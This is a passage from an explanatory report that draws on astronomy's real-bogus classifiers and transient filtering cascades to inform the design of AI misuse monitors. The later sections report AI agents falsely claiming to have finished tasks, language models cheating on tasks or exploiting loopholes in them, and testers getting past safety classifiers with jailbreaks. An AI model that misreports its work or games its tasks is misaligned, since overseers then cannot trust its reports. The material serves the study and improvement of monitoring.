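At a threshold of 0.5, braai missed 1.1% of the real test examples and wrongly accepted 2.9% of the bogus ones. At 0.65, both error rates were 1.7%. (The example classifier that screened 10 million conversations a day in the previous section has these error rates.)

Of 2,633 alerts from one night in May 2019, all from objects that people had confirmed as real, braai missed 18 and the random forest missed 282. Because people tend to confirm the detections that are easy to recognise, Duev and colleagues also used 21,641 alerts from known asteroids, which the team could identify automatically from their orbits. Braai missed fewer than 3% of these at any brightness, while the random forest missed about 5% of the bright ones and about 40% of the faint ones.

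Using braai's scores as probabilities requires correcting them for the base rate. The team weighted the training examples to even out a slight imbalance, so the network in effect learnt from an equal mix of real detections and artefacts. If nine in ten detections in the live stream are artefacts, even a score perfectly calibrated for that mix is too high. A score of 0.5 then means a 10% chance of being real, 0.9 means 50%, and about 0.99 means 90%. Sedaghat (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach to Real-Bogus Classification for LSST Alert Production*, calls the outputs of Rubin's planned classifier "pseudo-probabilities" because networks of this type do not normally estimate a probability distribution.

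The Zwicky facility attaches braai's score to each alert without removing any alerts, and each research group picks its own threshold.

### When the labellers agree and are wrong

Duev and colleagues also tested braai on labels from Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research. Up to ten volunteers looked at the three cutouts for each detection and chose "real" or "bogus".

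From the first campaign, the team took detections with at least six votes and kept the ones on which the volunteers and the old random forest agreed. A detection went into the "gold bogus" set of supposed artefacts if the random forest scored it 0.45 or less and fewer than 45% of volunteers called it real. When the team inspected the 1,196 detections in this set with more information, about 30% turned out to be real. Most of these were variable stars observed in difficult conditions. The volunteers could not have known this because they had no light curves, which record how a source's brightness changes over time. Under 5% of the 416 detections in the "gold real" set were mislabelled.

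Requiring agreement did not catch the mistakes because the random forest also lacked the light curves. When two methods lack the same evidence, they will often make the same error. If the team had kept the original labels, even a perfect classifier would have seemed to have a false-positive rate of about 30%.

Reviewers who label single chat messages without the rest of the conversation are in the same position as the volunteers. A second reviewer who sees the same message will catch careless mistakes but not those caused by missing context. A company would probably learn more by giving one reviewer the whole conversation, even if its classifier will later see only the message.

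### The kind of star that nobody injected

A smaller test camera took Rubin's first public sky data, Data Preview 1, in late 2024. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier for these data and a labelling exercise that exposed its main weakness.

A new telescope has few confirmed discoveries on which to train a classifier, so the team made its own training examples. It first added artificial point sources at random positions in simulated survey images, which gave 89,066 examples for the "real" class. For the "bogus" class, it drew an equal number at random from the detections it had not injected. Once the test camera was working, the team continued training on 183,046 sources from the camera's own images, again with injections. On test data of the same kind, the classifier found 98.3% of the real sources, and 97.9%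 of the sources it classified as real were real.

Over about three months, 35 team members then labelled more than 11,000 detections from a random sample, using the same three cutouts. They found about nine artefacts for every real source. The team also matched detections with asteroids with known orbits, then checked how many sources of each kind the classifier kept at a threshold of 0.5. A transient here is a source that appears and later fades, such as a supernova.

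| Kind of source | Detections | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System objects | 5,988 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Transients | 99 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| Variable stars | 316 | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The classifier rejected nearly every variable star. Recall across all three kinds combined is still 89%, because asteroids far outnumber the other two. Recall for transients is based on only 99 detections, so the true value could be anywhere from about 65% to 82%, but even 82% is far below the 98% from the test data.

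Acero-Cuellar and colleagues blame technical constraints at the time of training, which prevented them from injecting variable stars. A source injected at a random position rarely lands on a star. A variable star, however, appears in both the new image and the reference, so subtraction leaves a residue exactly where a star is. A bad subtraction looks much the same, and bright stars were the main cause of artefacts in the labelled sample. The way the team chose bogus examples may have made the problem worse, because some real variable stars were probably labelled as bogus in the training set since nobody had injected them.

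In *Real/bogus classification for variable stars*, a thread on Rubin's forum, a team member told kkruszynska that the team had known the classifier was unlikely to do well on variable stars. The 98% test result did not reveal the problem because the test set had the same gap as the training set.

Each detection got only one human label, so nobody can tell how often the 35 labellers would have disagreed. Artefacts were so common that if the labellers mistook 2% of them for real sources, about 15% of the "real" labels would be wrong.

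Rubin has since broadened the training data. The classifier for live alerts was trained on simulated data and on transients, variable stars and moving objects that people had labelled, according to Rubin Observatory's *Filtering and Reliability Scoring*. Some of the later labels came from Rubin Difference Detectives, a public Zooniverse project that Acero-Cuellar and colleagues mention in their separate note on the classifier. The team used the old version again for the observatory's next data release, but this time they removed nothing on the basis of its score (Bellm, Bernardinelli and colleagues, 2026, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 2*). The variable stars therefore stay in the catalogue with misleadingly low scores, and a better classifier can rescore them later.

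Another camera team avoided the gap by how it assigned its labels. *A GPU-Accelerated Transient Detection Pipeline for DECam Time-Domain Surveys* (2026) also relies on injections, 137,232 of them, because two months of images contained few real transients. But the team labelled as real every detection that was not a subtraction artefact, including variable stars and asteroids.

The developer of Lasair's own filter uses active learning, in which the classifier's output helps determine which examples a person labels next, usually those with the least certain classifications. This saves a lot of labelling and lets the developer train directly on the live stream. Active learning may be slow to find a kind of source that the classifier rejects with high confidence, so it makes sense to label some random detections as well.

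### Training without human labels

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, try to train a classifier without any human labels. They use images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii and inject artificial supernovae, mostly in and around galaxies, where real ones occur. The survey software recovered 51,550 of the 89,570 injections, and these form the real class. All 43,607 of the survey's own detections form the bogus class, although the team knows that some of them are real.

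To handle those wrong labels, the team adapted a method called co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side on the same data. In each small batch of examples, each network selects those whose labels best fit its current predictions, and the other network learns only from those. A supernova labelled "bogus" usually fits badly, so it tends to be left out. The standard method discards the worst-fitting examples regardless of class. Since nearly all the wrong labels are in the bogus class, the team's "asymmetric" version sets a separate discard rate for each class.

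To make the problem harder, the team then relabelled some injected supernovae as bogus. The table shows accuracy on single detections that people labelled for the evaluation.

| Wrong labels added to the bogus class | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Asymmetric co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| 35% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

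Co-teaching clearly helps once the labels are bad, but the asymmetric version has a large lead only in the last row. To keep the classes balanced, the team removed examples as it added label errors, which shrank the training set from 95,157 to 30,475. The smaller training set, rather than the label errors, may explain some of the decline down the table.

The classifier appeared much more accurate on whole objects than on single detections, but the whole objects tested were unusually clear cases. A majority vote over each object's detections classified 304 of 306 objects correctly. From 3.9 million objects, the team had kept 342 with good light curves, mostly by requiring detections on at least six nights, and then dropped the 36 that people could not classify. Applied to the full set, the same voting rule classified 269,968 objects as transient, most of which the telescope had detected on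 only one night. A monitor that must act on a single conversation is closer to the case of these one-night objects than to that of the 306.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also improved the calibration of their scores, cutting the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 6.3 to 3.75 percentage points. They measured this on a set in which 53% of detections were real, so anyone using the scores on a live stream would still have to correct them for that stream's base rate.

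### Moving a classifier to another telescope

A new survey can also adapt a classifier trained on another survey's data. In *Transfer learning for transient search with small-field optical survey telescopes*, Pranshu, Misra and colleagues (2026) did this for the International Liquid Mirror Telescope in India, which sees only a narrow strip of sky and had provided 367 real and 380 bogus training examples. They first trained a network on 12,681 examples from the Zwicky facility. They then reduced the resolution of the Indian images to match the Zwicky ones and continued the training on them, with much smaller adjustments at each step so that the network kept most of what it had learnt.

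They tested three versions on 269 real and 334 bogus detections from an earlier observing season:

| Training data | Accuracy | Real sources missed | Artefacts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwicky only | 91.5% | 45 | 6 |
| Indian telescope only | 90.5% | 22 | 35 |
| Zwicky, then Indian telescope | 97.3% | 5 | 11 |

The first two versions are about equally accurate, but they fail in different ways. The borrowed network missed one real source in six at the new telescope and accepted hardly any artefacts. Astronomers could easily overlook the missed sources, because the list they saw would look clean. Training with a few hundred examples from the new telescope fixed most of this problem.

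The 97.3% is probably a little high. When Pranshu and colleagues repeated the training 20 times, the average was 95.6%, compared with 91.8% for networks trained on the Indian data alone. The real test examples were also all known asteroids and variable stars, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the network would do on supernovae.

Two details of the Zwicky training set also matter for AI monitoring. Many of its labels came from another classifier, run by the alert broker ALeRCE, and the team preferred examples that ALeRCE had scored fairly highly. The team checked all the bogus examples by eye but only a sample of the real ones. The new network may therefore have learnt some of ALeRCE's mistakes and seen too few of the hard cases. The team also added about 900 artefacts that lay near a galaxy. Supernovae usually occur in galaxies, so without those examples the network might have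 learnt to treat a galaxy in the picture as evidence that a detection was real.

### Where AI monitors get their labels

An AI company looking for rare harms can't start the way Rubin did, by labelling a random sample. Rubin's 11,000 labels yielded roughly 1,100 real sources. At the guessed rate of one harmful conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 11,000 conversations would most likely contain no harmful ones, and finding 1,000 would take about 100 million labels. The company has to find harmful examples some other way, and any method it uses will miss some kinds of harm.

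A classifier for monitoring AI usually starts from a written policy that tells people or models what to label as harmful. Sedaghat points out that the astronomers' label "real" combines two properties, being an object in the sky and having changed, and that a constant star has only the first. "Harmful" is similarly ambiguous. A novelist's murder scene has violent content but no violent intent, and if some labellers record the content and others the intent, the classifier will learn an inconsistent mix of the two. Even clinicians working with OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. A policy also leaves out any harm that its writers did not foresee.

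Synthetic conversations serve the same purpose as injected supernovae. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the training data for the kind of system the company deployed with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Staff wrote a list of permitted content, such as a recipe for mustard, and prohibited content, such as a recipe for mustard gas. Claude then generated prompts and replies for each category, translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The team added harmless queries from contractors to reduce false alarms, for much the same reason that Pranshu and colleagues added artefacts near galaxies.

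On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. That is a good result for a system that blocks replies automatically, but a team reviewing each extra refusal would have 38,000 cases for every 10 million requests.

Realistic synthetic conversations are harder to make than realistic injected supernovae. Astronomers know that a distant supernova appears through their telescope as a point of light, blurred in a way they can measure from stars in the same image, and they add it to a real image, noise included. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a person planning an attack writes. Synthetic conversations depend on what the policy's writers imagine and what the model generates, so whole kinds of harm may be missing, as variable stars were at Rubin. Testing on more synthetic conversations would not reveal the gap, so the company needs at least some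 real cases for the test, even if it has too few for training.

Harmless examples are easier to find. A company could follow Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues and treat all its ordinary traffic as harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, only about 100 labels in 10 million would be wrong, a far lower error rate than in any bogus class in astronomy. This works less well for more common problems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because many real cases would be labelled harmless. The approach also means training on users' private conversations, which a company may have promised not to do.

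Red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, give more realistic examples of attacks, and the labels are reliable because the testers record what they were trying to do. But because the testers are working against the system, their examples are unlikely to include someone who slides into a delusion over several weeks, or an agent that deletes the wrong files while following an innocent request.

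Past enforcement provides real cases: banned accounts, confirmed reports and flags that reviewers upheld. But the old detector chose most of them. If it never flagged threats in Portuguese, the archive holds few such threats, and a classifier trained on it may learn to ignore them too. Worse, the missed threats may be in the ordinary traffic that the company uses as harmless examples. Braai's real examples had a similar bias, since most had already passed through astronomers' filters, but Duev and colleagues could check it against asteroids whose orbits were known independently. An AI company's closest equivalent is a case that reaches it from outside, such as a police inquiry about a user whom its systems never flagged. Such cases will be few and skewed towards harms that someone noticed, but they don't depend on what the old detector flagged.

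## Adding context and filtering in stages

The volunteers who mistook variable stars for artefacts had no record of how the stars' brightness had changed. Brokers supply this kind of evidence, which lets a series of fairly simple filters do what one good classifier can't.

### What brokers add

A real-bogus score estimates whether a detection is real, but not what kind of object produced it. To work that out, a broker looks up the detection's position in existing catalogues. A flare at the position of a catalogued star probably comes from that star, while a new point of light at the edge of a galaxy may be a supernova.

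The broker also attaches the object's brightness history, which can change how astronomers judge the object within days. *Real-time Discovery of AT2020xnd* (2021) describes an unusually fast explosion that passed a Zwicky filter on 12 October 2020 and again on 14 October. Astronomers did not save it for further study either time. When it passed again on 16 October, it had faded far below its peak, a drop that takes ordinary supernovae weeks.

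Requiring repeat detections helps filter out cosmic rays and asteroids. A cosmic ray appears in only one exposure, and an asteroid has usually moved by the next. The Zwicky searches in *Searching for gravitational wave optical counterparts with the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2024) therefore require two detections at least 15 minutes apart.

Finally, many brokers run classifiers for particular types of object, though the options for users vary. ALeRCE's classifier for Rubin's alerts, a beta version in spring 2026, uses image cutouts to sort objects into ready-made classes: supernovae, variable stars, active galactic nuclei, asteroids and artefacts. It gives a probability for each class. (An active galactic nucleus is a galaxy's centre that flickers as gas falls into a black hole.) Users can also download an object's brightness history. Fink lets users choose from models tailored to specific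 research questions.

Lasair's users write their own filters, which can use more than its catalogue matches. Lasair also matches alerts with gamma-ray and X-ray detections, and its first labels include "a supernova near a known galaxy", according to the University of Oxford's *UK scientists open real-time window to the Universe* (2026). ANTARES lets users define fully custom filters. Brokers do not always differ much, and Rehemtulla and colleagues complain in their 2025 review that many duplicate one another's work.

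*A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (Ngeow, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) compared two brokers, ALeRCE and Lasair, on 40 objects from Rubin's early alerts. Older catalogues listed all 40 as possible RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate regularly, and the team confirmed 32 of them from their light curves. The team found that ALeRCE gave a correct variable-star label to about 70% of the objects and Lasair, which relies on catalogue matches, to about 40%. Nine objects had a variable-star label from both brokers and a high score in the older catalogues, and all nine were real RR Lyrae stars. Requiring both labels and a high score would have excluded every false candidate, but also 23 of the 32 real stars.

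### The Bright Transient Survey filter

The Bright Transient Survey combines most of these checks in one filter. It aims to take a spectrum of every supernova or similar explosion in another galaxy that reaches magnitude 18.5 (smaller magnitudes are brighter). The survey uses the Zwicky facility's public alerts, and over 100,000 arrive each night. The filter leaves about 50 new candidates, of which about 7 are new bright transients (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot*).

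*The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. II* (Perley, Fremling and colleagues, 2020) describes the main conditions, and *Towards An Integrated Optical Transient Utility* (2020) gives many of the exact cutoffs. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

| Condition for passing | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Real-bogus score of at least 0.2 from the older classifier and 0.1 from braai | Artefacts |
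| No very bright star nearby (up to 20 arcseconds away) | Artefacts that bright stars cause |
| No probable star within 2 arcseconds | Variable stars |
| Two detections about half an hour apart, and no match with a known asteroid | Asteroids |
| No long record of detections on top of a bright catalogued object | Active galactic nuclei |
| Brighter than magnitude 19 at some point | Faint sources |

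The score cutoffs are low compared with the 0.5 and 0.65 at which braai's developers tested it. This is because a supernova rejected at the start is lost for good, while later conditions catch many of the artefacts that get through. *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey I* (2019) reports that the 0.2 cutoff kept more than 99% of real detections, and that the team kept its 2018 filter simple to avoid missing any.

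That first filter let through several hundred stars and active galactic nuclei every night. In June 2019 the team added braai, the asteroid catalogue and the rule about long histories, which cut the false positives to about 50 or fewer. The team was also able to shrink the old exclusion zones around bright stars, because the star catalogue sometimes mistook a galaxy for a star and the filter then rejected supernovae near it. The filter also makes an exception for some sources that are at their brightest so far, because they might be supernovae near a galaxy's centre.

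The filter needs a separate condition for bright stars. A bright star is in every image, so the subtraction can fail in the same place every time and produce false alerts even if the filter requires repeat detections.

*GROWTH on S190425z* (2019) reports how many alerts such conditions removed in another Zwicky search, this one for the flash from a merger of two neutron stars. Of 19,990 alerts with a good enough real-bogus score, 10,045 were far enough from a bright source, and 990 of those also had the required repeat detections. In a larger set of 118,446 alerts, the two conditions removed almost the same shares, about half and then nine-tenths.

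The Bright Transient Survey's 100,000 alerts can't be meaningfully divided by its 50 candidates, because the candidates are sources and one source can produce many alerts. The training data for BTSbot, a program that automates the choice among candidates, contain 839,663 alerts from 19,558 sources, an average of 43 per source. Confirmed bright transients average 51 alerts each, and known active galactic nuclei and similar variables average 98. Counting alerts therefore gives the variables about twice the weight they would have in a count of sources.

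Seven good candidates in 50 is a precision of 14%. Most of the other 43 are real too, mainly active galactic nuclei, variable stars and supernovae that never become bright enough for the survey. People can check 50 candidates a night.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is a series of filters in which each stage sees only what the one before it passed, usually with the cheapest stages first. The gain in precision can be enormous. With 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, the example classifier with 1.7% error rates had a precision of 0.06%. Suppose two more classifiers, equally accurate, check whatever it flags, and all three make their mistakes independently. Each one multiplies the odds by about 58, so the final odds are

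(1 / 99,999) × 58³ ≈ 1.9

which is a precision of about 66%. Recall falls only to 0.983³, or 95%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose instead that a tenth of the first stage's false alarms come from fiction, and that every later stage also flags them by mistake. The table compares this case with the independent one.

| After stage | Harmful conversations left | False alarms if errors are independent | Precision | False alarms if a tenth are shared | Precision |
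|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 170,000 | 0.06% | 170,000 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 97 | 2,890 | 3.2% | 19,600 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95 | 49 | 66% | 17,000 | 0.6% |

When the stages share errors, the third one helps little. It removes most of the remaining 2,600 or so false alarms that aren't fiction, but it passes all 17,000 that are. A fourth or fifth classifier of the same kind would pass them too.

The odds formula still works if each stage's error rates are measured on the items that reach it. The second classifier wrongly flags 1.7% of harmless conversations in the whole stream, but 11.5% of the first classifier's false alarms, so it multiplies the odds by 8.5 instead of 58. The third multiplies them by only 1.1. A company that tests each stage separately on ordinary traffic will overestimate how much the later stages improve the odds.

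Even a small overlap between the classifiers' false alarms can make most of the final flags wrong. This happens if more than about one in 1,800 of the first stage's false alarms pass all the later stages. Overlap between the classifiers' misses, however, reduces the number of harmful conversations lost. If all three miss the same 1.7%, the cascade loses two of the 100 instead of five.

A later stage can still remove many false alarms if it has information the earlier ones lacked, whereas another model reading the same message might not help at all. Suppose a fourth stage can read the user's earlier conversations, which include a plot outline and several chapters. If it clears 95% of the remaining false alarms and keeps 98% of the harmful cases, about 850 false alarms and 93 harmful conversations remain. Precision is then about 10%, and the total fits the earlier example's budget of 1,000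 cases a day.

### Conversation and account history

For an AI monitor, the most readily available context is the rest of the exchange. Anthropic's earlier safeguards against help with weapons used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. A reply that calls its chemicals "food flavourings" can look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found a serious way past the old pair 13 times in 695,000 attempts, and past the new classifier twice in 226,000. The new classifier's rate is about half the old one, but with only two successes the difference could easily be chance.

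Harm that develops over several messages is harder to detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on synthetic conversations about cyberattacks that start innocently and become malicious. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of these, compared with 9% of attacks in a single short prompt. A detector that needs much less computation missed 26% and 9%, respectively.

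Account history adds older context, but a second flag on an account is weaker evidence than a second detection in the sky. A second detection helps rule out cosmic rays, which are gone by the next exposure, whereas harmless activity may trigger the same flag again, as when a crime novelist sends another murder scene. Repeated flags probably mean more when they come from unrelated conversations or from detectors that look for different things.

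### Cheap probes and larger classifiers

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation. A probe avoids most of it by reusing work the monitored model has already done. The probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or piece of a word). Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion calculations per token.

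Anthropic tested a cascade of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic throughout December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, so the cascade ran alongside the live service without acting on its flags. A probe screened every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The full cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic. The table compares it with earlier designs.

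| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100%) | Share of production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The average compute per exchange is the compute for the first stage plus the share of exchanges it passes on times the compute for the second. In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on 10% of exchanges, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The first stage accounts for most of that. A probe uses almost no compute, so a system that starts with a probe and passes 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier needs only about an eighth as much as the third system.

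The 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' cost, not of Claude's. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the old pair added about as much, the new cascade would add less than 1%.

At a flag rate of 0.05%, reviewers would still receive 5,000 cases for every 10 million exchanges. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

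The final decision also uses the probe's score, weighting it 55% and the classifier's 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This is evidence that a different view of a conversation can reduce shared errors. But the probe and the classifier still depend on the same words, so neither can use evidence from another conversation that would clear a novelist.

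In Google's cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues measured error as a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The best combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. Another setting did slightly better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. These results come from test sets, but they informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

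The same tests suggest that the detectors share errors because some kinds of harmless prompts are harder for both to classify. On short, ordinary prompts, the team's chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% and Flash 0.3%. On harmless questions about computer security, such as how a famous breach happened, the rates were 6.7% and 14%. Suppose such questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, and that the two detectors' errors are independent within each group. Both would still wrongly flag the same prompt about three and a half times as often as they would if their errors were independent across all harmless traffic.

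A stage that uses little compute can still detect misuse well. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the company Reflection AI that keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score also reflects earlier messages. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra processor for the probe, it slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6%. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Both monitors' thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for a first stage, but if it were the same on ordinary traffic, it would mean up to 500,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations.

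OpenAI's cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, starts instead with a fast topic filter, which checks, for example, whether a conversation is about biology. A classifier that uses more compute then checks for harm.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also serve as a later stage without special training. The operator gives it a transcript and asks whether anything went wrong. This is convenient, but two 2026 studies found that the models they tested were often poor at this task.

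*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies AI agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. An agent might tell an airline customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. The main dataset has 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions, including 8,146 successes and 616 false claims of success. Advani trained a simple detector on the words and word pairs in these sessions and compared it with five language-model judges. When each method could flag 10% of sessions, the detector found 72% of the false claims, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%.

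Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because false claims made up about 7% of the sessions used to score the detector but nearly half of those used to score the judge. If 47% of cases are false claims, a judge that flags 10% of cases can find at most 21% of the false claims, even if every flag is correct.

The detector does seem better, but by a smaller margin. A fairer measure is how often a method gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 50%. On tasks the detector had not seen in training, it scored 83% and the best judge scored 64%. The 72% figure probably comes from an easier test with familiar tasks, since it implies a score of about 90% on this measure.

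Half of the detector's flags at the 10% rate were wrong, and it did much worse when trained on airline sessions and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

Advani attributes the judges' failure to their trust in confident closing messages. Giving them the full task specification did not help. The missing evidence was in the database, and Advani suggests that high-stakes systems should compare the agent's claim with the record there. In telecom sessions, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false claims made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail sessions. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, so other differences may explain the gap.

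In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on 3,010 answers and transcripts, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code or cheating on a task. The table gives the results for four of the models, first with a plain yes-or-no question and then with a request to quote evidence. The "odds" columns show how much a flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour.

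| Judge | Missed | False alarms | Odds | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence | Odds, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | × 2.4 | 7% | 58% | × 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | × 2.0 | 13% | 53% | × 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | × 1.8 | 20% | 36% | × 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | × 2.0 | 25% | 50% | × 1.5 |

Asking for evidence made all four judges miss fewer cases, but three of them raised many more false alarms, and their flags became less informative. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both counts. After fine-tuning on 153,581 examples, a smaller Qwen model missed 70% of the cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in its task, up from 49%.

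The harmless examples in this benchmark are difficult because each answers the same request as a misbehaving one, so the false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. They may be about right for a second stage, which receives only cases that already looked suspicious. A judge that only doubles the odds of misbehavior at that stage adds little to a cascade.

### The privacy cost of context

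Rubin can send a year of past measurements with each alert without affecting anyone's privacy, but an AI provider's equivalent is people's private writing. To clear the novelist, the provider's system has to open conversations that no detector flagged, which might be about an illness or a divorce. The provider must also have kept every user's conversations, so even users it never flags lose some privacy. If it looked up the history behind every first-stage flag in the example, it would open the past conversations of up to 170,000 people a day, fewer than 100 of whom would have done anything wrong.

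One response is to consider privacy when ordering the stages and to check the history last. If the lookup comes after the third stage, it affects about 17,000 conversations a day, even when a tenth of the false alarms are shared. Software could also read the history before any reviewer does, so that a reviewer sees it only if the case remains open. That limits how much staff see, but it won't satisfy someone who objects to the storage or the automated reading.

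Removing personal details interferes less with training a detector than with investigating an alert. A detector can learn from user traffic without knowing who wrote it, and the traffic in Kramár and colleagues' datasets had these details removed. An investigator using account history needs to know which conversations came from the same account, but the company could identify the account by a code instead of a name until someone has to act.

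The company could also keep less, such as only the dates and scores of past flags. But the novelist's record would then show a long series of flags for violence and none of the chapters that explain them. Keeping less text protects most users but can also make it harder to clear someone who was flagged by mistake.

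## Sending cases to the right follow-up

Filtering leaves an astronomer or an AI provider with a short list of cases. Astronomers then mainly have to decide which objects get a spectrum. An AI provider has several kinds of follow-up, so it also has to decide which kind each case should get.

### Which transients get a spectrum

A spectrum usually identifies a transient, because each chemical element absorbs or emits light at particular wavelengths. Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarf stars, show silicon but no hydrogen, whereas type II supernovae show hydrogen. But a spectrum needs a much longer exposure than an image, and most spectrographs can observe only one object at a time, according to *MALLORN* (2025), which presents a set of simulated Rubin observations.

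Magill, Nicholl and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics*, expect Rubin to discover about a million supernovae a year. They expect astronomers to get spectra for only a few percent of Rubin's discoveries, even with dedicated programmes on several telescopes. If 3% of the supernovae got spectra, about 970,000 a year would go without. Spectra of Rubin's faintest discoveries will be especially hard to get, because most of the large programmes planned so far use fairly small telescopes, according to *The Via Project* (2026).

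The Catalina Real-Time Transient Survey, an older search, found far more transients than its team had time to follow up. The team preferred objects that were new and probably still brightening, or that had stayed bright for a long time. It gave type Ia supernovae lower priority because several other surveys were following them. That still left too many objects, so the team concentrated on those brighter than magnitude 20 and favoured those in faint galaxies, according to *Spectroscopic Classification of Extragalactic Transients from CRTS* (2025).

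Software now supplies some of the evidence for such choices. *DETECT* (2026) describes a program that checks every hour whether newly reported transients lie in galaxies of known distance. Astronomers can use the distance to calculate an object's true brightness, and may spot an unusually luminous explosion before anyone takes a spectrum. Magill and colleagues want to avoid wasting urgent observations on active galactic nuclei, which flicker for years and can wait. Their rule compares a new detection with the earlier average brightness at that position and with how much that brightness varied. A supernova usually stands out on both measures. They prefer this simple rule to machine learning for surveys that count supernovae, because the people counting need to know which supernovae the selection misses.

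The choice changes when one exposure can cover many objects. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona takes thousands of spectra at once. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) proposes ranking patches of sky each night by how many transients in them are bright enough to observe. Only about 30% of those transients would be the type Ia supernovae the project wants. That precision is acceptable because an extra target adds little observing time, though it would be poor for a spectrograph that takes one object at a time.

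### How BTSbot chooses

BTSbot chooses among the 50 or so candidates that pass the Bright Transient Survey's filter each night, which people used to do. For each alert, it takes the same three image cutouts as braai, plus 25 numbers, including braai's score, the source's brightness, the number of earlier detections, the days since the source was brightest, and the distance to the nearest catalogued object. One branch of the network processes the images and another processes the numbers. The last layers combine the two branches' outputs into a score from 0 to 1.

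BTSbot's score estimates whether the source is, or will become, an explosion in another galaxy that reaches magnitude 18.5. The network therefore has to recognise a supernova and predict how bright it will get. The input does not include the 18.5 limit, so the network has to learn it from examples.

The team used at most 100 alerts per source so that long-lived sources, some with over 1,000 alerts, would not dominate the training. For active galactic nuclei and other variables, it kept the latest 100, because a source's record grows as the survey watches it, and BTSbot would mostly be used on sources with long records. Early versions trained on a random selection did markedly worse.

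BTSbot scores each alert separately, but telescopes observe sources, so the team needed a rule for turning a source's scores into one decision. Under the standard rule, BTSbot requests a spectrum once a source has two alerts that score at least 0.5 and are at least as bright as magnitude 19. If the source also reaches magnitude 18.5, the request becomes more urgent. Rehemtulla and colleagues tested both rules on sources held back from training and on sources from August and September 2023.

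| | Held-back sources | Recent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 98.7% |
| Precision, standard rule | 84.6% | 81.0% |
| Precision, with the 18.5 condition | 93.0% | 92.0% |

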